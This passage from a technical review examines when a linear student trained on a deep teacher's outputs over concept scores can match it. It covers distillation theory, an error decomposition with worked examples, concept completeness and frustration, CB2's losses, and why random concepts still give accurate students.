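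Phuong and Lampert draw three explanations for the success of distillation from this analysis.

- **Data geometry** is how well the inputs line up with the teacher's weights. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and only 20 examples, the transfer risk fell as κ rose.
- **Optimisation bias** matters when n is below d, because many weight vectors then fit the teacher's outputs perfectly. Gradient descent from zero finds the projection. On handwritten 0s and 1s, with 784 pixels and 100 examples, adding random components that left the fit unchanged generally raised the transfer risk.
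- **Strong monotonicity** means that an extra example never increases the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's. Training on labels has no such guarantee. Learners for which extra examples helped more often also had lower risk, but Phuong and Lampert note that this is only a correlation.

The bound is loose for models with very many inputs. Ji and Zhu (2020), in *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks*, studied wide networks that behave like linear models over a huge number of random features. With so many features, almost every input is nearly perpendicular to the weights, so p(β) stays at 1 until β is close to 90°, and the bound guarantees nothing. They replaced the bound with p(90° − α), where α is the actual angle between the student's and teacher's weights after training on all n examples. The new bound is tighter, but it requires estimating α first and is still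 uninformative for small samples.

### Which assumptions fail for a deep teacher

The most important assumption is that the teacher is linear in the student's inputs, and Q2L isn't linear in the 584 concept scores. Q2L can give two photographs with identical scores probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, because it responds to something the concepts leave out. The student then can't satisfy both equations. If it minimised the cross-entropy on just these two photographs, it would predict the average, 0.55, for both. With 10,582 photographs and 585 unknowns, training finds a compromise. More photographs make that compromise more stable, but the student still doesn't match the teacher. The guarantee that extra examples never hurt also no longer holds.

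Some of the other assumptions are easy to repair. For example, a concept that always scores 1 supplies the missing bias. Others fail in ways that matter for InFiConD. The theorem requires inputs with a probability density, which makes any d examples almost certainly independent. But Huang and colleagues set negative scores to exactly zero, and the scores for concepts such as "sofa" and "armchair" are presumably correlated, so it may take far more than 585 photographs to get 585 independent equations. They also use an L1 penalty, which moves the solution away from the best match, and stop training after ten epochs.

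*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the linear set-up to students too small to represent the teacher. It models the student as a subspace of the teacher's parameter space, so the student can learn at most the teacher's projection onto that subspace. The justification is that compressed models usually keep the teacher's architecture with fewer layers or attention heads. A weighted sum of concept scores keeps none of Q2L's architecture, so this extension doesn't cover it either.

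### A better answer or a faster one?

If the teacher is imperfect, we can ask whether training on the labels would eventually have produced the same student. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) prove that it would in a fairly general linear case, which includes logistic regression. The teacher uses all the inputs and the student uses only some of them, and the student converges to the same weights whether it trains on the labels or on the teacher's probabilities.

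When the teacher is a fully trained logistic regression whose inputs include all of the student's, replacing the labels with the teacher's probabilities doesn't change which weights are best for the student. This is because, for each of the teacher's inputs, multiplying every example's error (the label minus the teacher's predicted probability) by that input's value and adding up the results gives zero.

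A teacher's outputs can help a linear student find its weights faster. Each step of stochastic gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and its target. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the student already predicts 0.7. The label is still 1 or 0, so training on it moves the weights anyway, while a teacher's output of 0.7 leaves them unchanged. Xie and colleagues show that the advantage grows with the variance of the labels given the input, which is 0.21 at a probability of 0.7 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. A photograph usually either contains a sofa or doesn't, so the labels in PASCAL VOC have little such variance, and by this theory the benefit there should be small.

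With unlimited data, a deep teacher also leads to the same linear student as the labels if, among photographs with the same concept scores, its average probability equals the share that really contain the class. Otherwise, the student inherits the teacher's error. This is consistent with Phuong and Lampert's result, in which the student recovers a fixed teacher from very few examples. A teacher that has learned from more data than the student has can pass on some of what it learned, and it can also score unlabelled photographs.

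Dang, Patil and Rinaldo studied linear students that see only a linear teacher's predictions on new, unlabelled inputs in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026). Such a student can beat its teacher or do much worse. For linear regression with a penalty on large weights, they prove that the best weighted combination of the two models' predictions beats the teacher for almost any strength of penalty. Finding that combination requires some labelled data. If the teacher were a deep network, the combination would also still need the opaque model that the student was meant to replace.

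Adding true labels to the loss is the more common safeguard. Ji and Zhu found in 2020 that labels make learning less data-efficient but limit the damage from a mistaken teacher. Suppose the loss gives the teacher a weight of 0.9 and the label 0.1, at a temperature of 1. If the teacher gives the true class a probability of only 0.2, the student's best prediction for that class is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. This correction assumes a student that can fit each example separately, which a linear student usually can't. In Ji and Zhu's experiments, the labels stopped helping once the teacher was more accurate than the best student trained on labels alone.

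### Information-theoretic bounds

Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, drop the requirement that either model be linear. They bound the student's generalisation gap, which is its average loss on new data minus its loss on the data it trained on. The bounds depend on a quantity K, the "distillation divergence". It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two processes, one that produces a training set and a teacher, and one that produces a teacher-labelled training set and a student. The results are

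gap of student ≤ gap of teacher + σ√(2K)

gap of student ≥ c × (gap of teacher) − K/η

where σ measures how much the teacher's gap varies, and c and η are constants that describe its distribution. If the teacher's gap is 0.03, σ is 0.01 and K is 2, the student's gap is at most 0.05. The lower bound means that a student can generalise much better than a poorly generalising teacher only if its training process is very different from the teacher's.

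Li and He show that, for a linear teacher with Gaussian noise and a student restricted to a lower rank, K is at most the sum of four terms. These are the teacher's prediction error, the part of the teacher that the student lacks the capacity to represent, the mismatch in how uncertainty is spread across the teacher's and student's weights, and the random variation in the teacher's training. The capacity term grows in proportion to the number of examples, so more data doesn't remove it.

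These bounds offer little reassurance about a linear student of a deep network. They require that the teacher's training could have produced any model the student's training can produce. Training Q2L would presumably never yield a weighted sum of 584 CLIP-S4 scores, in which case K is infinite and the upper bound sets no limit. A small generalisation gap also doesn't guarantee a small error, since a student that does equally badly on training photographs and new ones has a gap of zero. Li and He leave experiments to future work.

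### An experiment with concept scores

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. Its system, CBM-Suite, is a concept bottleneck model with a frozen ResNet-50 vision encoder, a linear final layer, and concepts that GPT-3 suggested from the class names. The concept encoder learns to reproduce scores from SAIL, a model that matches images to text as CLIP does. This encoder has two versions, one fully linear and one with a non-linear step between two layers.

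The teacher is a linear probe on the same ResNet-50 activations. The loss for the final layer combines the error on the true labels, a penalty on the weights and the mismatch with the teacher's outputs. Tapli and colleagues trained the models with and without the teacher term on ImageNet100 (100 classes of objects and animals) and Places365 (365 kinds of scene).

| Dataset and concept encoder | Without teacher | With teacher | Linear probe (the teacher) | Share of gap closed |
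|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100, linear | 87.96% | 90.37% | 91.30% | 72% |
| ImageNet100, non-linear | 82.27% | 85.56% | 91.30% | 36% |
| Places365, non-linear | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% | 13% |

(Tapli and colleagues also give 85.47% for the second model with a teacher.) The teacher helped every time, but it closed most of the gap only when the concept encoder was linear, the one case close to Phuong and Lampert's assumptions. With a linear encoder and several thousand concepts, a weighted sum of concept scores can match the probe exactly, provided the encoder preserves the information the probe uses. Accuracy is also least informative about the concepts in this case, since random strings worked almost as well.

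The cancellation argument applies to the linear version too, because its concept scores are weighted sums of the teacher's inputs. With no penalty and enough training, a student trained on labels alone should reach the same solution as one that also has the probe's outputs. The gain of 2.41 points therefore probably comes from the penalty or the length of training, rather than from information that the labels lacked. The distillation term also makes the penalty a smaller part of the total loss. A run on labels alone with a weaker penalty would have separated this effect from any benefit of soft outputs, but Tapli and colleagues kept the settings the same.

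They also varied the vision encoder and the image-text model that supplies the concept scores. For ImageNet100, the table shows how many percentage points the distilled models fell short of the linear probe on the same encoder.

| Vision encoder | Linear probe | CLIP | SAIL | FLAIR | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 2.14 | 5.74 | 4.30 | 1.18 |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 0.50 | 3.44 | 3.04 | 0.98 |
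| Franca | 94.10% | 0.44 | 5.70 | 4.02 | 0.42 |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 0.72 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 0.42 |

A better vision encoder makes the probe more accurate, and generally the concept model too. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the choice of encoder matters more than the choice of image-text model. This is true of accuracy, but the gap between the concept model and the probe depends more on the image-text model. With Franca as the encoder, the gap is 0.42 points for SigLIP and 5.70 for SAIL. The ablation used ResNet-50 and SAIL, the pair with the largest gap in the table, so distillation had more room to help there than it would with most other pairs.

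The teacher in every row is a single linear layer on top of a deep encoder, and the student uses activations from that same encoder. Both are simple readouts of one deep network, so even the smallest gap doesn't show that a linear student can match a deep classifier. A student of Q2L also has to imitate the attention layers between Q2L's image encoder and its final linear layer.

### Other controlled comparisons

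Few experiments compare a linear student trained on a teacher's outputs with an otherwise identical one trained on labels. Xie and colleagues ran one on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, with students that received 100, 300 or 500 of the teacher's input components. The students with a teacher consistently approached the best weights in fewer steps than those without one. However, the teacher was also a logistic regression, not a deep network, and the researchers measured distance to the best weights rather than accuracy.

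The clearest evidence that a linear student gains accuracy from a teacher's outputs comes from experiments with noisy labels. Dang and colleagues describe work by Das and Sanghavi (2023) and by Jeong and Chung (2025) in which one linear probe over frozen features was trained on the labels and a second was trained only on the first probe's soft outputs. The second probe tolerated more wrong labels and could be more accurate. This is close to the comparison needed here, but the probes took raw activations as inputs instead of concept scores.

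*Interpretable Few-Shot Learning via Linear Distillation* (Asadulaev, Kuznetsov and Filchenkov, 2019) reported 80.1% accuracy on handwritten digits from ten examples per digit, against 67.9% for logistic regression. This does not show whether a linear student gains from a deep network's outputs, because the teacher was a linear map, not a trained deep network. The method also fits a separate linear model for each digit and picks the one whose output is closest to the teacher's, which makes the combined classifier non-linear. That extra flexibility, rather than the teacher's soft outputs, could explain the whole improvement.

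## Where does a linear student lose accuracy?

Some of InFiConD's linear students came close to their teacher's accuracy, but the students for sofas and dogs fell short by 17 and 9 points. The concept scores may leave out information the teacher uses, or the teacher may combine concepts in a way that no weighted sum can match. The student may also have the wrong weights because of a regularization penalty, a small dataset or short training. The right fix depends on the cause. For example, more data can't supply a missing concept.

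### Splitting the error

Take one class. Let t be the teacher's logit for a photograph, c the photograph's concept scores and s(c) the student's logit. The split needs two more functions of the scores. One is m(c) = E[t | c], the teacher's average logit over all photographs with scores c, which has the lowest squared error of any function of the scores. The other is ℓ(c), which has the lowest squared error of any weighted sum plus a bias. Then

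t − s = (t − m) + (m − ℓ) + (ℓ − s)

and squaring and averaging over photographs gives

E[(t − s)²] = E[Var(t | c)] + E[(m − ℓ)²] + E[(ℓ − s)²]

The first term on the right is the information error, the variance in the teacher's logit among photographs with identical concept scores. The second is the linearity error, the distance between the best function of the scores and the best weighted sum of them. The third is the fitting error, the distance between that weighted sum and the one training produced.

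The cross terms from squaring the sum average to zero. Among photographs with the same scores, t − m averages zero by the definition of m, while m − ℓ and ℓ − s don't vary, so the product of t − m with either one also averages zero. The remaining cross term is the product of m − ℓ and ℓ − s. The second factor is a weighted sum of concept scores plus a constant, and m − ℓ is uncorrelated with every concept's score. If it were correlated with one, changing that concept's weight would reduce the error of ℓ, and ℓ wouldn't be the best weighted sum.

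The first two terms are standard in statistics. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) splits an ordinary regression in the same way, into a linear fit, "nonlinearity" and "noise", and the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) sets the proof as an exercise. The information error comes from things in the photograph that affect the teacher but not the scores. Calling it "noise" would be misleading here, because a trained network always gives the same photograph the same logit.

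InFiConD's students minimise cross-entropy rather than squared error. The same split holds for them, with Kullback–Leibler divergences in place of squared distances, if ℓ is the weighted sum with the lowest cross-entropy.

### A worked example

Suppose the concept set has two concepts, A and B. Each is present (1) in half of the photographs and absent (0) in the rest, independently of the other. The teacher also responds to a factor D, which is +1 or −1 equally often, is independent of both concepts and isn't in the concept set. The teacher's logit is

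t = 4AB + D

The best weighted sum is −1 + 2A + 2B.

| A | B | Teacher's logit | Average, m | Best weighted sum, ℓ | m − ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 or 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 or 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 or 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 or 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The teacher's logit has a variance of 4, of which the weighted sum explains 2. The last column is always 1 or −1, so its mean square, the linearity error, is 1. The remaining 1 is the information error, which comes from the unseen factor D.

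Any fitting error adds to this loss. If a sparsity penalty pushes the weight of B to zero, the best remaining student is 2A, and the error grows by another 1. Limited data usually adds less error. A least-squares fit without a penalty adds roughly p/n of the remaining error, where p is the number of weights (counting the bias) and n is the number of training examples. With three weights and 100 photographs, that is 3% of 2, or 0.06. InFiConD's 585 weights and 10,582 photographs would give 5.5%, so a shortage of photographs probably explains little of its gaps. Unfinished training may explain more, since hand tuning narrowed the sofa student's gap without adding concepts or a hidden layer.

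The information error also depends on the concept encoder. If the encoder gets B wrong on a random 10% of photographs, the information error rises from 1 to 1.72, the linearity error falls to 0.64, and the student explains only 1.64 of the variance. The student's weight on B drops from 2 to 1.6, although the teacher relies on B as much as before.

The weights also depend on which photographs the student is trained on. Buja and colleagues show that this happens whenever the target isn't linear. In the example, if A and B were each present in 90% of photographs, the best weights for the same teacher would be 3.6 instead of 2. For the same reason, different random samples of photographs give different weights even when the target has no noise.

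### From squared error to accuracy

The student in the example explains only half of the variance, but it can still classify perfectly. Suppose the class counts as present when the teacher's logit is above 2, which happens exactly when both A and B are present. The student's logit is 3 when both are present and at most 1 otherwise, so the same threshold gives the same answer on every photograph.

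With a threshold of 0, the teacher also predicts the class whenever D is +1, but D is not one of the student's inputs. The two agree on only 62.5% of photographs, and no other function of A and B could do better. So the same student, with the same squared error, can agree with its teacher on every photograph or on fewer than two-thirds of them, depending on the threshold.

Exclusive-or is the worst case for a weighted sum. Let X be 1 when exactly one of A and B is present, and let t = 4X + D. The variance of t is now 5, of which X contributes 4. X is 1 in half of the photographs with A and in half of those without it, so A alone does not help predict X, and neither does B. The weights that minimize squared error are therefore both zero. The student gives every photograph a logit of 2, and the entire contribution of X becomes linearity error. If the weights are chosen for accuracy instead,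 a threshold can get at most three of the four combinations of A and B right.

This example also shows why adding a concept may not help. If the concept set had only A, the teacher's average logit would be 2 whether A was present or absent, so the linearity error would be zero and the information error 5. Adding B makes the concept scores more informative about the teacher's logit, which reduces the information error to 1, but it also raises the linearity error to 4, so the linear student's total error is still 5.

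De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues argue in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) that concept models lose accuracy by using one fixed formula for all inputs. They prove that a linear formula's worst error is at most proportional to the curvature of the function it approximates. A teacher should therefore be easy to imitate if each concept adds about the same amount to its output whatever else is present, and harder if, for example, "wheel" matters only when "handlebar" is also present. Real teachers presumably fall somewhere between these cases.

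### Measuring what the concepts leave out

Measuring the information error requires knowing how closely the best function of the concept scores, linear or not, could reproduce the teacher. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines the "model completeness error" as the lowest root-mean-square error that any such function can achieve. For a single logit, this is the square root of the information error, so it is 1 in the example with AND.

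If this definition is taken literally, the information error can be zero. With 584 real-valued scores, probably no two photographs have the same list, so some function could look up the teacher's logit for each one. In practice, researchers fit a flexible model to the scores and use its error on new photographs to estimate the information error. They then estimate the linearity error from the extra error of an unpenalised, fully trained weighted sum.

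Kůr and colleagues did something close to this with a ResNet-50. They extracted 5, 25 or 50 concepts from its late activations using five methods, each with a decoder that rebuilds the activations from the concept scores. Four of the decoders were linear, and the network had only linear steps after that point, so for those four the output from the rebuilt activations was a weighted sum of the concept scores. Fitting other functions to the same scores reduced the error by at most about 9% (about 17% of the squared error). Most of the error was therefore information error, as far as they could tell. However, this setting favours a weighted sum because the concepts come from the teacher's late layers, where the teacher is linear.

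The completeness score is an earlier measure based on accuracy. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define it as

completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (teacher's accuracy − chance)

If a teacher with ten equally common classes is 90% accurate and the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores is 70%, the completeness is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. To estimate that best accuracy, Yeh and colleagues train a small network with 500 hidden units to turn the scores back into activations, then run the rest of the teacher on those activations. The small network isn't linear, so the completeness score reflects the information error and largely excludes the linearity error.

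They illustrate the score with a teacher that computes the exclusive-or of several independent concepts. Completeness is 1 with all the concepts and drops to 0 if any one is missing, because that concept alone can reverse every answer. A least-squares linear student would explain nothing in either case, so high completeness doesn't guarantee that a linear student will work.

Their 2019 result on film reviews was encouraging. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a network that was about 90% accurate at telling positive reviews from negative ones, which implies an accuracy of about 89% from the concepts. However, their method found these concepts by searching for directions that made completeness high, and they interpreted the directions afterwards by looking at examples. It also kept a separate score for every stretch of ten words, so the small network received far more than four numbers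 per review. A student with one score per concept would have less information. As Kůr and colleagues point out, completeness compares predictions with the true labels rather than with the teacher's outputs, so a concept set could have a high completeness without reproducing the teacher.

Concepts that people choose in advance can leave out much more. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) skipped the concept encoder and gave classifiers the attributes that human annotators had marked in the bird photographs Koh and colleagues had used. A small neural network did better than logistic regression and boosted decision trees, identifying 37.5% of the birds correctly among 200 species. Koh and colleagues' network without concepts had reached 82.5%, so by the formula above, the completeness of the annotations would be about 0.45.

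The 37% figure is only a rough guide, because a single annotator labelled each photograph, sometimes marking parts that weren't visible, and a yes-or-no label can't record how long a beak is. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat it as the centre of a plausible range, not as a ceiling. But papers on concept models often report more than 70% accuracy on these birds. Much of that accuracy must come from information in the predicted scores that the annotations don't contain.

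### When a missing concept distorts the others

In the worked example, D had nothing to do with A or B, so leaving it out didn't affect their weights. Real concepts are usually correlated, and a missing one can then change what the student learns about the rest. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, worked out how this affects accuracy when the concepts follow a Gaussian distribution and the label depends on whether a weighted sum of them, plus some noise, is positive. There is no linearity error in this model. If V is the variance that the known concepts explain and U is the variance they leave unexplained, the best possible accuracy from the known concepts is

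accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(√(V/U)) / π

Half of the variance now means an accuracy of 75%, against 62.5% or 100% for the two thresholds in the example with AND.

For example, suppose the logit is x + u, where x is a known concept with variance 1 and u is an unknown one. Let u = rx + e, where e is independent of x and also has variance 1. The logit is then (1 + r)x + e, so the student's best weight on x is 1 + r, and V = (1 + r)² = 1 + 2r + r². Parisini and colleagues interpret 1 as the signal in the known concepts, 2r as the extent to which the unknown signal reinforces or opposes it, and r² as the part of the unknown signal that the known concepts can recover.

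| r | Student's weight on x | Explained variance, V | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 81% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 65% |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The true weight of x is 1 in every row. In the last row, the student's weight on x is 0 because the missing concept cancels x's effect. Someone reading the student's weights would wrongly conclude that the teacher doesn't use x.

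Concept frustration is a contradiction between two known concepts and a hidden one. Parisini and colleagues illustrate it with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and uses two concepts, distance from the North Pole and distance from the South Pole. On the surface, one falls as the other rises. But if the traveller goes underground, both distances can fall at once, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth. All three pairs (north and south, north and depth, south and depth) are negatively related. In general, a triple is frustrated when the product of its three pairwise relations is negative.

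To detect frustration in a network, Parisini and colleagues take candidate hidden concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent activations using a few features from a large dictionary. They compare these features' directions with those of the known concepts, giving most weight to activation changes that affect a separate black-box classifier near its decision boundary. In 50 simulations of the traveller's problem, this weighted measure distinguished a round Earth from a flat one (p = 0.005), while ordinary geometric similarity didn't (p = 0.12).

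Across 600 synthetic datasets, frustration lowered the accuracy of concept bottleneck models, while black-box accuracy was about the same whether the hidden concepts opposed the known ones or reinforced them. The harm depends on the case. Suppose two known concepts have equal weights in the task and are positively correlated, and a hidden concept is related to both with equal strength, positively to one and negatively to the other. This triple is frustrated, but the reinforcing and opposing effects cancel. According to the formula, the student does better than if the hidden concept were independent, because it can recover some of the hidden signal.

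The evidence from real data is more limited. Parisini and colleagues tested the measure on sarcasm in news headlines and on photographs of gulls and terns. For each task, they had picked three concepts that formed a frustrated triple, which for sarcasm were positive sentiment, negative sentiment and intensity. In both tasks, adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the other two, with p = 0.049 over ten cross-validation folds. This shows that the measure responds to a missing concept the researchers already knew about, which is an easier test than finding an unknown one.

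### CB2

*Cutting the Black Box* (Atienza, Bresson and colleagues, 2024) contains some of the largest reported accuracy losses from distilling image networks into models over named concepts. Its system, CB2, uses CLIP to score each photograph against a list of concepts, then applies a softmax so the scores are positive and add to 1. In the main version, a language model suggested the concepts for each class, such as "trailer" and "heavy duty tires" for trucks.

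The student isn't quite linear. For a group of concept scores u_1, u_2, …, it computes

Σ a_i u_i + Σ b_ij min(u_i, u_j) + Σ c_ij max(u_i, u_j)

where the last two sums run over pairs of concepts, and all the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. CB2 divides the concepts into groups at random, applies the formula to each group, and then applies it again to the results to get the score for a class. The minimum is high only if both concepts are present, and the maximum is high if either one is.

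When concepts are 0 or 1, the minimum equals AB, so this student can represent the example above. CB2 can't represent exclusive-or, because exclusive-or is the maximum minus the minimum, which would require a negative weight.

Because its weights can't be negative, a CB2 student also can't count a concept directly against a class. In the bicycle example at the start, a negative weight on "handlebar" kept an ordinary linear student from predicting "car". The softmax partly makes up for the missing negative weights, because a higher score for one concept lowers all the others. But the weights add up to 1, so no class can score above the highest concept score. If the softmax gives the strongest concept 0.2, every class scores 0.2 or less, however confident the teacher is.

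| Dataset | Classes | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-18 | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | VGG | 85% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ViT | 95% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | ResNet-18 | 93% | 56% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | VGG | 91% | 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | ViT | 88% | 47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | VGG | 43% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | ViT | 78% | 27% |
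| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | ViT | 80% | 21% |

The student was more accurate than its teacher only on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Atienza and colleagues attribute this to the choice of concepts and CLIP's ability to recognise them in those photographs. When they instead used a dictionary based on common English nouns and adjectives, the student's accuracy fell from 91% to 37%. They think the student lost accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet because the concepts were too coarse to separate so many classes, and on Fashion-MNIST because CLIP learned from pictures quite unlike the dataset's black-and-white images of clothes. Both explanations concern information error, which comes from the concept set in the first case and the concept encoder in the second.

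The CIFAR-10 rows suggest that a linear student also loses accuracy for other reasons. The photographs, concepts and CLIP model were the same for all three teachers, so the concept scores were too. If the three students were also the same size, each could have reached 91% accuracy with the right weights. The VGG network's student still reached only 70%, well below its teacher's 85%. Neither missing information nor the form of the student can explain that result. The cause might be the teacher's outputs, the tuning of the training settings, or the extra loss term that aligns the student with the teacher's activations.

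Other concept models also do far better on CIFAR-100, but their raw accuracies are hard to compare. *AnyBottle* (2026) warns that a higher figure may only reflect a better encoder, so it compares each model with a teacher that uses the same encoder. The reported accuracy of LaBo, a concept model from 2023, is 68.1% in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan and colleagues, 2026), 71.0% in *Concept Flow Models* (2026) and 86.8% in the comparison by Tapli and colleagues.

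A hundred classes are not too many for a model that predicts from concept scores. *Concept Flow Models* compares models that have no teacher with a linear probe, which reached 77.5% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as CB2's ViT teacher. LaBo was 6.6 points below the probe and the post-hoc concept bottleneck model was 8.5 points below, while CB2's student was 51 points below its teacher. Tapli and colleagues' distilled model, which used a stronger encoder, reached 92.5%.

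CB2's choice of concepts also seems unlikely to explain most of the lost accuracy. In *Concept Flow Models*, a bottleneck model with random concepts reached 68.5% on CIFAR-100 and 89.2% on CIFAR-10. Unsuitable concepts therefore don't have to reduce accuracy to 27% or 37%, at least when the model can use the concept scores freely. Atienza and colleagues describe the general dictionary once as common words alone and once as common words added to class-related terms. If the second description is right, the dictionary still contained relevant concepts when accuracy fell to 37%.

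The way CB2 turns CLIP's output into scores may also affect its accuracy. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) found that plain CLIP similarities gave significantly lower accuracy than scores chosen so that a few concepts together reconstruct the image's representation.

Training an ordinary linear classifier, with positive and negative weights, on CB2's concept scores could separate these explanations. Atienza and colleagues don't report one, though they do report a decision tree on the same scores, which reached 81% on CIFAR-10. If the linear classifier reached about 70% on CIFAR-100, most of the loss would come from the constraints on the student or from its training. If it stayed near 27%, and more flexible models did no better, the loss would come from the concepts or CLIP's scores for them.

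## Can a linear student be accurate when its concepts mean nothing?

In *Concept Flow Models*, a bottleneck model with random concepts was much more accurate on CIFAR-100 than CB2's students were with task-specific concepts. Meaningless concepts can evidently succeed where sensible ones fail. Simple algebra explains why when the concept scores are weighted sums of a network's activations.

### The collapse into a linear probe

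Let f be the list of activations for one image, and let V be a matrix with one row of weights per concept, so that the concept scores are c = Vf. The student multiplies these by its own weights W and adds its biases b:

logits = Wc + b = (WV)f + b

WV is a single matrix with one row per class, so the student is a linear probe on f. The calculation doesn't use the names of the concepts.

The student can reproduce a probe exactly if the probe's weights for each class lie in V's row space, the set of all weighted sums of V's rows. If V has as many linearly independent rows as there are activations, the student can do this for every probe.

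Suppose a layer has two activations and the best probe for "tiger" is 3f₁ + f₂. The student has one score equal to f₁ + f₂, named "stripes", and another equal to f₁ − f₂, named "whiskers". With weights of 2 and 1, it computes

2(f₁ + f₂) + 1(f₁ − f₂) = 3f₁ + f₂

which is the probe. Renaming the concepts "invoice" and "Tuesday" would ruin the explanation without changing a single prediction.

Extra concepts make the explanation arbitrary too. If we add a third score, "paws", equal to f₁, then weights of 1 for "stripes", 2 for "paws" and 0 for "whiskers" also give 3f₁ + f₂. The predictions are the same, but "whiskers" no longer contributes to them. An L1 penalty doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the weights add up to 3 in both explanations.

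Random directions work as well as any others if there are enough of them. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) proved in *VLG-CBM* that the expected error in approximating a linear probe from random concept scores falls linearly with the number of concepts, reaching zero when there are as many concepts as activations. With 2,048 activations, 1,024 random concepts would remove half the error.

### Random strings and Roman law

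Tapli and colleagues tested this on ImageNet100 with two useless concept sets. One contained 2,500 strings of random letters, such as "hboxpfschan". The other contained words from Wikipedia's page on Roman law, such as "mancipatio" and "magistrate". With a linear concept encoder, CBM-Suite was over 85% accurate with either set. In one example, the top five concepts behind a prediction were "jurisprudentes", "fifth", "record", "links" and "handle".

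The algebra predicts this if the strings gave 2,048 independent directions, as many as ResNet-50 has activations. There were more than 2,048 strings, but they may not have given that many independent directions. The encoder learns to reproduce SAIL's scores, and each score is a dot product with SAIL's vector for the image, so the encoder should learn at most as many independent directions as that vector has entries.

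To fix this, Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between two layers of the concept encoder. With random strings as concepts, accuracy was then about 25 points lower than with relevant concepts and varied much more between runs. They conclude that the ReLU's non-linearity forces predictions to pass through the concepts.

This conclusion is too strong. The model with relevant concepts was about 85% accurate, so the one with random strings was still about 60% accurate, where guessing would get 1%. The algebra also still applies, one layer later. The encoder now computes c = V₂ ReLU(V₁f), so the student's logits are (WV₂) ReLU(V₁f) + b, which makes the student a linear probe on the encoder's hidden units. The concepts can affect accuracy because the encoder learned those hidden units by predicting concept scores. Random strings are presumably poor training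 targets, so the hidden units keep less information about the image. A fall in accuracy therefore shows that the concept set influenced the encoder, but not that the final layer uses the concepts' meanings.

Tapli and colleagues leave to future work a test of whether their distilled models encode label information outside the declared concepts. Distillation can't add such information to the concept scores, because the encoder is already trained when the final layer starts learning from the teacher, but it could lead the final layer to use more of any that is there. The test needs true values for the concepts, which are missing for those GPT-3 suggested for ImageNet100. The bird photographs come with annotated attributes, so the test could start there.

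### Checking relevance before training

If accuracy can't show whether a concept set suits a dataset, something else has to. Tapli and colleagues propose an entropy measure that requires no trained student. For each image, they take the similarity between the image and every concept from an image-text model, standardise it, keep the 100 highest values and turn these into probabilities p₁, p₂, … with a softmax. The entropy is

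H = −Σ p_k log p_k

The entropy is zero if one concept gets all the probability and log 100, or 4.605, if all 100 share it equally. The idea is that a relevant concept set should produce a few strong responses to each image, and so a low entropy. A second version averages the scores over all the images in a class before computing the entropy.

| Concept set | ImageNet100, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | Birds, SAIL | Birds, CLIP |
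|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.479 | 4.305 | 4.456 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.480 | 4.491 | 4.422 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.555 | 4.553 | 4.542 |

The measure works well with SAIL on ImageNet100, where the relevant concepts have the entropy of an even spread over 39 concepts, compared with 90 for Roman law and 96 for random strings. With CLIP, it doesn't separate Roman law from relevant concepts on ImageNet100, and Roman law scores higher on relevance to birds than the birds' own attributes. Tapli and colleagues nevertheless describe the separation as consistent across models, though they warn that relevance has to be judged separately for each image-text model.

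They also used entropy to clean up a concept set that was 75% bird attributes and 25% random words, by repeatedly removing the concept whose removal lowered entropy most. Random words made up 17.9% of the removed concepts, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. This is weak evidence, because random removal should pick random words about 25% of the time.

Even where the measure works, low entropy shows only that few concepts respond strongly. They could be the wrong ones.

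### Rebuilding the activations

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared named concepts with random projections. For the random models, they drew each concept direction at random, froze it, and trained only a sparse linear layer on the resulting scores. As they added random directions, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose towards that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Models with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than random ones of the same size, whether the names came from a labelled image collection, a database of common knowledge or GPT-3.5. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, the bird dataset and a synthetic dataset.

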